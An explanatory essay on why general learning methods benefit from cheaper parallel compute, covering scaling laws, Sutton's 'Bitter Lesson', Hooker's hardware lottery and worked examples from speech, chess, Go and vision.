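# Why general learning algorithms gain from more and better parallel computing, and how far this speeds their application

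## The argument and the terms it uses

A general learning algorithm is a method that learns from data or experience and that people can apply to many problems with little change. The main alternative is hand-engineered knowledge, meaning rules, features or structure that experts in a subject write into a system instead of letting it learn them. According to an influential argument in artificial intelligence, general methods do better in the long run because computers keep getting faster and cheaper, and general learning algorithms can use the extra computation to improve their results, while systems made of expert rules mostly cannot. *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), is the best-known statement of this argument. People often add that general methods are also quicker to apply in a new field, because nobody has to write the expert knowledge afresh.

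### Two ways to recognise speech

Researchers have used both approaches in speech recognition, the job of turning sound into text. For her doctorate at MIT, Lori Lamel wrote a program to identify the six English stop consonants (b, d, g, p, t and k) as an expert does from a spectrogram, a picture of the energy in a sound at each frequency over time (*Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading*, 1988). One rule treated a long delay between the burst of air and the start of voicing as strong evidence for p, t or k. Another took a burst with its energy at high frequencies to point to t or d, unless the neighbouring vowel was made at the front of the mouth, which made k and g just as likely. Lamel chose the cut-offs between "short" and "long" by eye from histograms of sample measurements, and a person looked at the spectrogram and typed answers to the program's prompts.

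The program's first choice was right for 88% of 94 test consonants, all of which people had already identified correctly both by ear and by eye. Lamel found the work much harder than she had expected, mainly because expert readers notice and weigh more than they can put into words.

By contrast, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a single system that learned to predict transcripts from sound. It was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio in many languages, collected from the internet. On standard tests it often matched earlier systems without being adjusted for any particular test. Lamel had a different aim, which was to understand how people read spectrograms, but the comparison shows where the human effort went in each project.

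The line between the two kinds is blurry, though. In the 1970s a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek built speech recognisers using statistics. As Jelinek (2009) recounts in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the program looked for the string of words W that made P(A|W)·P(W) largest, where A is the sound, P(A|W) is the probability of that sound given those words, and P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words. IBM estimated the first from recordings and the second largely by counting three-word sequences in text. People still supplied a pronunciation dictionary and an inventory of about 50 speech sounds. The argument is therefore about how much to build in, because every learner has an inductive bias, meaning built-in assumptions that make it prefer some solutions to others. Hand-engineered knowledge is one source of that bias.

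### Why a neural network suits parallel chips

Most of today's general learning algorithms train neural networks. A network turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers through a series of layers, and its behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside those layers. Training means repeatedly showing the network examples and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. Inference means running the trained network to get answers.

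Each layer does much the same calculation. To produce one output number, it multiplies each input number by its own parameter and adds up the products. With k inputs and n outputs, the parameters form a k by n table, and the inputs for m examples processed together form an m by k table. Computing all the outputs is then a matrix multiplication, which takes about 2·m·k·n floating-point operations, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A job's compute is the total number of FLOP it uses, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second.

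A layer with three inputs and four outputs, applied to two examples, produces eight numbers. Each takes three multiplications and about as many additions, for 48 FLOP in all. None of the eight calculations depends on another, so they can all be done at the same time. In a real network, the layer's table of weights might be 4,096 by 16,384, which makes 67 million parameters and over 130 million FLOP for every fragment of text, and the calculations are just as independent. The layers must still be computed in order, because each uses the output of the one before.

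An accelerator is a chip built to do many simple calculations like these at once. Common kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU) and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers then at Google DeepMind, describes the core of a TPU as typically a grid of 128 by 128 multiplying units that all work together. Another chapter, *All About Rooflines*, gives the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100 GPU as about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

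A cluster is a large number of accelerators joined by fast links so that they can work on one job. Two chips can share a matrix multiplication if each takes half of the inputs, computes half of every sum, and sends its partial sums to the other to be added. The textbook's chapter *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them* points out that training on ten thousand chips is, in the abstract, the same computation as training on one. However, sending the partial sums takes time, which is one of the limits to parallel work.

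Matrix multiplication's share of a network's work depends on whether one counts arithmetic or running time. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured both for the training of one layer of BERT, a language model from Google, on the GPUs of the time. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the floating-point operations (FLOP) but only 61% of the running time. The rest of the time went to steps that do little arithmetic but fetch a lot of data from memory. A chip that did the matrix multiplications instantly would have sped up the training of that layer by a factor of about 2.6.

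As a rule of thumb, a whole training run takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, where tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads. Each layer needs three matrix multiplications, one to make the prediction and two to work out how to correct it, and each multiplication uses two FLOP per parameter. A model with a billion parameters that reads a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. One H100 at peak speed would take 70 days. A thousand would take under two hours if the work divided perfectly among them, but in practice it never quite does.

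### What more compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to the compute, data or parameters that went into training it. In terms of compute, the usual form is

L(C) = L_min + a·C^(−b)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts examples, and C is the training compute. L_min is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute one used. The rest is the reducible loss, a·C^(−b), where the constant a sets its size and the positive exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as C grows. The same compute could go into a bigger model or into more data, so researchers normally fit the curve to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, as *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) does.

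Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/b) times the compute, as Zhao and Ren (2026) show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. If b were 1/4, for example, each halving would take 16 times the compute.

| Compute (first run = 1) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Each successive cut of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute. Going from 0.8 to 0.6 takes about 3 times the compute, from 0.6 to 0.4 about 5 times, and from 0.4 to 0.2 16 times. Real exponents can be much smaller than 1/4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that they are small in many language-model experiments, and at b = 0.1 each halving would take 1,024 times the compute.

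Returns on this curve diminish sharply but predictably, and they do not stop within the fitted range. Zhao and Ren treat an exponent as describing one family of models over the measured range, and a forecast grows less certain the further it reaches beyond the test runs. Changing the data or the training method can also alter the curve's shape. Loss is only a stand-in for usefulness, and a smooth fall in loss can look like a sudden jump in ability if the test is scored in a nonlinear way.

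### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the case for general methods is a chain:

1. Compute gets cheaper and more plentiful.
2. General learning algorithms can use all of it.
3. Built-in knowledge therefore stops paying.
4. One method then serves many fields, with less work for each.
5. So progress compounds, as wider use pays for more compute and better methods.

The supply of compute is the easiest part of the argument to measure. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that these chips' speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while their prices took about five years to double. So price-performance, the number of calculations per second that one dollar of hardware buys, went up.

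The claim that general methods can use whatever computing power becomes available is a separate one, and it requires both learning that divides well across chips and enough data to learn from. Early on, the need for computing power was part of the appeal. Jelinek says that IBM took up speech recognition because it feared that demand for faster computers would disappear, and somebody suggested that speech would need a lot of computing.

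The argument depends most on its third step, and the scaling law helps show what that step assumes. Suppose expert features halve the reducible loss at every scale, which amounts to halving a. With b = 1/4, a system without those features needs 16 times the compute to match one that has them. If chips double in speed every 1.43 years, the same number of chips running for the same time will provide that much compute in under six years, or sooner if the system's developer also buys more chips. Under these assumptions, hand-engineered knowledge gives only a temporary advantage.

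But this comparison assumes that the team with the expert features does not add computing power. If that team also buys the new chips, and its features still work at the larger scale, it keeps its lead for good. Sutton accepts that knowledge and compute need not conflict, but replies that they tend to in practice, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale. This is a claim about how research goes, so only a record of cases can settle it.

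Other knowledge changes b. A molecule stays the same when it is rotated or shifted, and a network with that fact built in has six fewer dimensions to learn. In Zhao and Ren's derivation, such a network has a steeper curve, so its advantage grows with compute. This result is theoretical and rests on idealised assumptions, but it shows that the third step does not follow from the first two by logic alone.

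The fourth claim does not follow from the third either, because a general method might beat every specialised one at the largest scale and still be the slower choice in a small field with little data and money.

### Two senses of speed

"Faster application" can mean less time to build a working system in a new field, or less time from a working system to wide use. In speech recognition, IBM's group started in 1972 and by 1984 had a recogniser that took dictation from a 5,000-word vocabulary in close to real time, so the first stage took twelve years. According to *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), speech recognition entered everyday products only with the deep-learning systems of the 2010s, so the second stage took another quarter of a century or more. Where the first stage ends depends partly on what counts as a working system. IBM's had to be trained for each speaker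 and needed a pause between words, so one could fairly say that it did not yet work.

Keren and colleagues, at Meta, also give a clear example of speed in the first sense. Their recogniser covers more than 1,600 languages, and speakers of a language it lacks can add it with a handful of recordings and transcripts. The result is less accurate than full training would give, but it comes quickly because Meta had already done the slow work, which was now gathering data rather than writing rules. Meta gathered 3.84 million hours of speech in 1,239 languages for the first stage of training, then commissioned recordings with a target of ten hours from ten native speakers in each of 350 to 400 languages.

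Compute matters for the second sense mostly through inference, because answers that cost less to produce can reach more people. Meta released model versions ranging from 7 billion parameters down to 300 million, the smallest for low-power devices. The same team reports that some speakers of small languages have no device that supports their script, an obstacle unrelated to chips.

### Rival views

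Few critics deny that compute matters. The "hardware lottery" view is that a method often wins because it fits the chips of its day, so the success of matrix-heavy learning is weaker evidence of its merits than it seems. Others credit much of the gain to better algorithms and data. Some expect built-in knowledge to keep helping wherever data are scarce or the structure of a problem is known exactly. Still others accept the whole case for general methods but think that organisations, laws and habits determine how quickly the methods are widely used, however fast they improve.

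## The case for general methods that use more computation

Sutton's essay argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have ended up the most effective. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of each unit of computation, which he calls a generalised form of Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). Far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, yet most AI researchers have worked as if the amount were constant.

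### Why researchers build knowledge in

When compute is fixed, adding human knowledge of a subject is one of the few ways to improve a system. Compute is nearly fixed over the life of one project. If the amount a dollar buys doubled every 1.7 years, a dollar would buy about 3.4 times as much by the end of a three-year project and about 450 times as much after fifteen years. A doctoral student who needs results in three years may therefore be right to use expert rules, even if the field would be better off without them in fifteen years.

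Sutton argues that a system full of human knowledge improves quickly, levels off, and by then is hard to convert into one that could use the new computers. He says people grow attached to an approach they have invested in. Hand-written rules also don't improve with more computation. A faster computer would have run Lamel's rules for reading spectrograms in less time but given the same answers, and each exception she noticed required another rule. Sutton thinks the exceptions never run out, because the world is endlessly complex. He would build in only methods that can find and capture this complexity, and he advises against building in even simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry.

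### Why search and learning keep scaling

Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much compute they get. One is search, which means working through many possibilities and choosing the best. A chess program considers its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those and so on, then scores the positions it reaches. If looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by six, then six times the compute lets the program look one move further without being rewritten.

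The other method is learning, where extra compute allows a larger network or more training examples. In games, search and learning work together. A program can play against itself and learn from the results a value function, which estimates how well a position will turn out. The search then uses that estimate to judge positions. Self-play also generates the training data, so more compute produces more data as well as more learning from it. Language models mostly lack this advantage, which is why Sutton has doubts about them.

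### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching very deeply. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. Sutton recalls that they took this badly, saying that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way.

Michael Nielsen, who calls himself an interested outsider to the field, tested this case against a paper by three of Deep Blue's builders. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second at its peak, using chips IBM had made for chess. But it scored those positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge, including experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One feature concerned rooks, which are usually stronger on a column that no pawn blocks. If the blocking pawn could capture an enemy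 pawn, and so might soon leave the column, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the credit for an open column. The builders considered this feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

Nielsen concludes that Deep Blue was a hybrid, and he seems to be right, but a narrower form of Sutton's point survives. The researchers Sutton criticises wanted knowledge to replace search, whereas Deep Blue's builders used it to judge what the search had found. Their knowledge remained useful as the search grew deeper. Deep Blue's special chips also complicate Sutton's point, because its builders did not simply wait for ordinary computers to get cheaper.

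Go fits the essay better. Researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game, and Sutton judges that this work proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search at scale. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that AlphaGo was in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, an earlier program that learned backgammon. He added that AlphaGo's designers had also found a better way to search, so compute does not fully explain its success.

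The essay's example from speech recognition is a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each with some probability of producing a given sound. The entrants using hidden Markov models needed much more computation, and they won. Their statistical approach still relied on some human knowledge, such as that in IBM's pronunciation dictionary.

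In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges, for tube-like shapes called generalised cylinders, or for SIFT features, a hand-designed description of small patches of an image. Sutton says that modern networks have discarded these and keep only convolution and certain invariances. Convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position, so a network that learns a pattern in one corner can recognise it in another. But people still built in the fact that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image, which is a symmetry, and Sutton elsewhere advises researchers to leave symmetries out. The vision case shows people building in less knowledge over time, and at a more abstract level.

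The argument also depends on which cases are counted. Nielsen notes that nobody uses deep learning to make pocket calculators or operating systems, and that human insight has done far more than Moore's law for factoring large whole numbers. He objects that excluding such cases as not AI problems would define AI as whatever resists hand-written methods. Sutton himself told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

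### How long the general method takes to win

"Ultimately", the word Sutton uses for when general methods win, could mean five years or a hundred, as Nielsen complains. An invented example shows what the date depends on. Suppose a specialised method scores 60 on some test today and gains 2 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A general method scores 40 and gains 10. After n tenfold increases, the scores are

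specialised: 60 + 2n

general: 40 + 10n

The two are equal when n = 2.5, which means 10^2.5, or about 316, times today's compute. Both methods then score 65.

On a fixed budget, with price-performance doubling every 1.7 years, compute grows tenfold in 5.6 years. It reaches 316 times its starting level, where the methods cross, after about 14 years. But AI companies have raised their budgets. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that training compute has grown fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 1.7 years, and the methods cross after about four years.

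The general formula is

years to crossing = (gap in today's scores ÷ difference in points gained per tenfold) × years per tenfold

| Change to the example | Compute needed | Fixed budget | Fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 316 times | 14 years | 4 years |
| Specialised method starts at 50 | 18 times | 7 years | 2 years |
| General method gains 6 per tenfold | 100,000 times | 28 years | 8 years |
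| Specialised method gains 8 per tenfold | 10 billion times | 56 years | 17 years |
| Specialised method gains 10 per tenfold | no crossing | never | never |

Faster growth in compute shortens the time to every crossing by the same factor, about 3.4. The difference between the two slopes matters more, because that time grows without limit as the difference shrinks towards zero. So the example depends most on the assumption that built-in knowledge makes the specialised method's gains plateau, as Sutton claims. If that knowledge keeps helping at every scale, as the features in Deep Blue may have done, the general method could overtake the specialised one very late or never.

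The four-year figure also depends on rapid growth in spending. Cheaper chips would supply only about 5.4 times the compute over those four years, so the remaining factor of 58 would have to come mainly from larger budgets, which cannot grow at that pace for long. Once budgets stop growing, progress slows to the rate shown in the fixed-budget column.

Before the general method overtakes it, the specialised method performs better, scoring 61 points to 45 in the example after three years on a fixed budget. Nielsen guesses, though he says he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten a self-taught program like AlphaZero if anyone had built one in 1997.

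### Whether language models are an example

Sutton does not share the common reading of his essay as a reason to train ever larger language models. He told Patel that these models clearly use massive computation, and will scale with it up to the limits of the internet, but that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Language models would then be another example of his lesson that methods relying on human knowledge lose to more general ones.

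Calling training text built-in knowledge stretches the term, because a language model learns grammar and chemistry from data, not from rules that people write into it. But the supply of text, like that of expert rules, does not grow with computing power. With more chips, a Go program can play more games against itself, while the stock of human writing grows only as fast as people write.

Sutton's alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward when they turn out well, and adjusts. He argues that a language model has no goal of this kind, so in normal use it gets no feedback on whether what it said was right. Patel answered that most people who favour language models agree that future compute will go mainly into learning from experience, but expect to start from a model that has already learned from text. By then, language models further trained with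 reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge does not have to be bad, but said that in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because people get locked into it. He also replied that proving things in mathematics is like planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. His argument about human knowledge is weaker than it sounds because it relies on the historical pattern, and how far that pattern extends is in dispute.

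In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton said "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach supersedes language models. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he proposed a design called OaK ("options and knowledge"). An OaK agent would set itself problems, much as a baby does with a new toy, and build up more abstract knowledge by solving them. He hopes the core could be about five pages of code. But he has no large-scale example, because conventional neural networks that keep learning tend to forget what they knew or lose the ability to learn.

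In July Richard Sutton left Keen Technologies, the company of the programmer John Carmack, to found a start-up called Oak Lab. In his announcement he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). A few days later he told the World AI Conference in China that learning from human data had reached its limit because many of the best sources were used up (金, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*). In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, called synthetic data (training data made by a computer) "a big mistake". They want a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, so Sutton does not seem to be simply recommending more chips.

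Sutton says that ordinary generative AI cannot make discoveries because it cannot tell which of its new ideas are good. But he accepts that systems which also check their results can be truly creative, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. His examples include AlphaProof, which has its mathematical steps formally checked, and Claude Code, a programming assistant built on a language model. This qualification narrows the dispute a good deal, to how far such systems can go where nobody can easily check the answer, and whether text is the right place to start.

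Sutton has critics on both sides. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, agrees that language models depend on human knowledge but doubts that any method for language could do without it. In a game, the rules settle who won, so a computer can generate new information by playing. Much of what a language model has to capture, however, is human knowledge. A computer can generate more examples of summaries, but it cannot make up the facts that go into them. On the other side, a commentator at The Algorithmic Bridge treats every neural network as an instance of the lesson and attributes GPT-6's work on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, to scale.

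Rogers's argument seems persuasive for facts about people and the things they have made, but less so for mathematics, programming and much of science, where proofs, tests and experiments can supply new information.

### Diminishing returns

Ord does not deny that scaling has worked, but he argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that the curves people cite as proof of its power show very steep diminishing returns. In a scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The charts look encouraging because both axes are logarithmic. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3, and in most of life people would expect a clear improvement from 70 times the resources. Ord says better algorithms reduce the compute needed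 by about a factor of three each year, but each further improvement in performance still multiplies it by as much as before.

Ord considers AI progress impressive per year but poor per dollar. He still thinks investors had good reason to pay, because there was a lot of room to increase spending, and a modest gain in quality might be worth a very large sum if it let AI do more of the work that people do.

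None of this contradicts Sutton's argument, which requires only that general methods gain more from compute than their rivals do, even if both improve slowly. Ord's point matters most for estimating the date. If each step costs many times the last, rapid progress depends on budgets that keep multiplying, and this dependence is the weakness of the four-year figure above.

In October 2025 Ord made a similar case about the reinforcement learning that companies were adding to language models. He estimated that raising a typical score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80% took 10,000 times as much compute for this training. Letting the finished model reason for about 100 times longer gave the same improvement. The early gains had added little to total training compute, because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of it. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of the compute used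 for pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) increases the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord also thought that pretraining compute had stalled, so he expected less progress from compute than many people did.

He blamed the poor scaling on how little information a reward gives the learner. He estimated that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as predicting text does. This is awkward for Sutton, who wants agents to learn from experience. When Patel asked whether reward is too small a signal, Sutton answered that an agent learns from everything it senses and that reward is a small part of that. This is reasonable in principle, but nobody has yet shown such agents working at scale.

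The 2026 evidence went against Ord's forecast. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's internal figures for log-perplexity, a language model's loss on text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) concludes that *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

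A small drop in loss can also come with a large gain in ability. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step at about 0.91. After an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, OpenAI's systems began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics one after another. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is only 16%, and on Ord's own exponent it would take about 37 times the compute, far less than a million times. This estimate is rough because OpenAI fitted the 2020 curve to different text.

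Part of the reason may be that loss is an average per token. If the loss, measured with natural logarithms, falls by 0.15, a typical 100-token passage becomes e^15, or about 3 million, times more probable under the model. Whether the loss has halved is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has improved.

Still, the new figures do not overturn the diminishing returns, because they plot loss against date, while a scaling law plots it against compute. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, without separating the two, and only partly to automation. The test text also came from OpenAI's own codebase, which may not be typical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the measure a good candidate for tracking AI, but quotes an observer who thinks that a very large part of the acceleration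 in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than from using more of it. Loss fell slowly until early 2026, which is consistent with the stall that Ord described in 2025, but the fall then sped up.

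## The case that hardware decides which methods win

A chip reaches its top speed only on certain kinds of calculation, so cheaper chips help some methods much more than others. Sutton, by contrast, treats compute as one quantity that keeps getting cheaper. Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. If so, some of the evidence that general methods win may only show that methods suited to today's machines win.

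In her account, an idea succeeds only if several things go right at once. In 1837 Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer that could in theory do any calculation. He never built it, partly because he had trouble making the parts precisely enough, and engineers rediscovered its main ideas about a century later.

Hooker, who worked at Google when she wrote the essay, says that neural networks may not be the only good approach, but she does not call them a mistake. She also admits that it is hard to know how a failed idea would have done on other hardware, a problem that affects nearly all the evidence for her argument.

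### Why neural networks had to wait

Most of the parts of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, existed decades before it worked well. Researchers invented backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust each parameter, in 1963, then reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. They had deep convolutional networks by 1982 and were training them with backpropagation by 1989. Most of the field accepted deep learning only about three decades later, a delay Hooker attributes mainly to the computers available.

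A central processing unit (CPU) can follow almost any list of instructions, but it fetches its data from memory through a single narrow channel. Engineers call this limit the von Neumann bottleneck. Training a network with several layers relies on matrix multiplication, which uses many numbers in many small steps, so it soon used up the channel's capacity.

Researchers were calling for massively parallel machines by the early 1980s, and a few built chips for neural networks in the 1990s. But each new version needed custom silicon, and there was no mass market to share the cost. Video games gave GPUs a mass market. Drawing an image repeats the same simple arithmetic for a huge number of pixels, which is close to what a neural network layer needs. Researchers began to train networks on GPUs in the 2000s, and scores on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, then jumped as networks got deeper.

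Machine translation followed a similar path. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, recount that in 2013 faster GPUs helped researchers revive a 1997 neural design that encodes a sentence in one language and decodes it into another. By 2016 Google Translate had switched to neural networks.

### From 16,000 cores to three machines

Two experiments give a rough measure of the GPU's advantage. Both trained networks on unlabelled images, and the networks learned to detect faces and cats. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) used 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores for three days to train a network with a billion connections. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines and reproduced some of the same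 results. Each machine had four GPUs and two quad-core CPUs, for a total of 12 GPUs and 24 CPU cores. Hooker gives the figure as two CPU cores and four GPUs, which is closer to a single machine.

The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the price of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at about $20,000.

Google's nine-layer network shows that by 2011 CPUs could train networks with many layers, at roughly 50 times the cost of using GPUs. Hooker writes that this wasn't possible, which may have been true in the 1980s. By her figures, CPUs became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, which is a doubling every three years. At that pace, a fifty-fold gap takes about 17 years to close. So GPUs probably brought deep learning forward by a decade or two, rather than making possible something CPUs could never have done. This estimate is crude, and the wait might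 have been longer because CPU progress was already slowing.

Coates and colleagues also had to change their network to suit the chip, as Hooker would expect. Each neuron looked at a small patch of the image, and their first code ran at 300 billion FLOP/s on GPUs capable of more than a trillion. They then made whole blocks of neurons look at the same patch. This turned the work into many ordinary matrix multiplications, and the main steps ran at 700 to 885 billion FLOP/s.

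But extra scale did not help by itself. The best face-detecting neuron was right 88.2% of the time in a network with 1.8 billion parameters, and 86.5% of the time in their largest network, which had 11 billion. They suggested that networks of that size might need new algorithms.

### Symbolic AI had tools of its own

Hooker applies the same reasoning to symbolic AI, the earlier approach, in which people wrote down facts and decision rules, as Lamel did for spectrograms. It made up most AI research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. The field's favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, made logical rules easy to write and neural networks awkward. Researchers working on networks mostly used low-level languages such as C++, and good software for deep learning began to appear only in the 2000s. Hooker thinks symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it suited the available tools.

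This is another explanation for a habit that Sutton attributes to short projects and to people's attachment to their own ideas. But symbolic AI also counts against her argument. It had its own languages and, in the 1980s, even machines designed for LISP and Prolog, such as those of Japan's fifth-generation computer project, and it still lost. One possible answer is that, unlike GPUs, those machines never became cheap mass products.

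### Capsule networks

Hooker's main recent example is the capsule network, a design for recognising images. An ordinary neuron outputs one number, but a capsule outputs a list of them. The overall size of these numbers represents how likely it is that a particular object is present, and their pattern records properties such as its position and angle. Capsules for parts, such as a nose, pass their output to capsules for wholes, such as a face, through a repeated calculation called routing by agreement. The designers hoped this would let the network recognise an object from any viewpoint.

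Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, argue that software for accelerators makes a few large, fixed operations extremely fast, and that this hinders new ideas. They found that capsule operations ran reasonably well on CPUs and badly on accelerators, according to The Morning Paper's summary, *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019). Their best solution was to build the operations from ones the software already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. Tools that write new GPU code automatically helped little. Even for an ordinary convolution, an hour's search produced code that was eight times slower.

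Some of this was a fixable software problem. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) describes hand-written GPU code that made one slow step about four times faster.

But capsule networks seem to have had faults that better hardware would not fix. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, trained 121 versions on small sets of images, where slow code matters least. The capsules did not form a hierarchy of parts and wholes. In one design with 16 capsules in each layer, a capsule in the middle layers sent its output to fewer than two of the 16 above it, almost regardless of the image. By the fourth layer, about ten of the 16 did not respond at all. The best capsule network scored about 60% on ImageNet, against about 91% for the leading networks of the time.

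The case shows that accelerators make unusual ideas hard to test, but it's a poor example of a good idea that lost for that reason. Hooker's defenders could still say that easier experiments might have led someone to a better version of the idea.

### How chips and methods reinforce each other

Hooker expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised. In 2020 a new chip typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and it made commercial sense only if it would be used for more than three years. Chip designers therefore favour calculations they are sure people will still need, above all matrix multiplication. The new chips make networks that rely on it cheaper to train, so more researchers use such networks, which makes matrix multiplication an even safer choice for the next chip. An idea that needs a different calculation gains little from the new chips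 and falls further behind with each generation.

Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, points out that hardware's influence on which methods win also has the benefit of concentrating effort on ideas that people can use right away. He worries, though, that chips designed around Transformers, the dominant type of language model, will crowd out model designs that might be better in the long run. Algorithms now change in weeks or months, far faster than chips. He recommends chips that can run a wider range of methods, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

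In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) makes a stronger claim, that GPUs made the Transformer the easy choice and the field mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. Seol's evidence is that different areas of the brain have different structures, and that convolutional networks learned to recognise images from much less data than later designs needed. But convolutional networks also run very well on GPUs, so hardware can't be the main reason people moved away from them.

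### Whether the lock-in held in 2025 and 2026

In a Transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Older recurrent networks read the tokens in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation for long texts but made the networks harder to divide across chips. If current chips strongly locked the field into attention, alternatives to it should have failed on those chips.

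At first the evidence pointed that way. The Chinese company MiniMax (2025) said it had returned to full attention for its M2 model because kinds that need less computation still had "some way to go". LMSYS (2025) called this a pragmatic choice and said that a new kind of attention also needs mature tests, data and infrastructure, which is close to Hooker's point that several things have to go right. But VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the variants MiniMax tried were also worse at connecting clues across a long document. In May 2026 MiniMax said that its next model would use a new form of sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others.

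In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Transformer with a modern kind of recurrent layer, keeping the model's size and training speed about the same. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. During inference, each recurrent layer needed about 1 MB of working memory, compared with 16 MB for the attention layer it replaced. The hybrid did slightly worse on two of four held-out tests, and in smaller trials, hybrids using a different recurrent layer, Mamba-2, fell behind the plain Transformer at the largest size.

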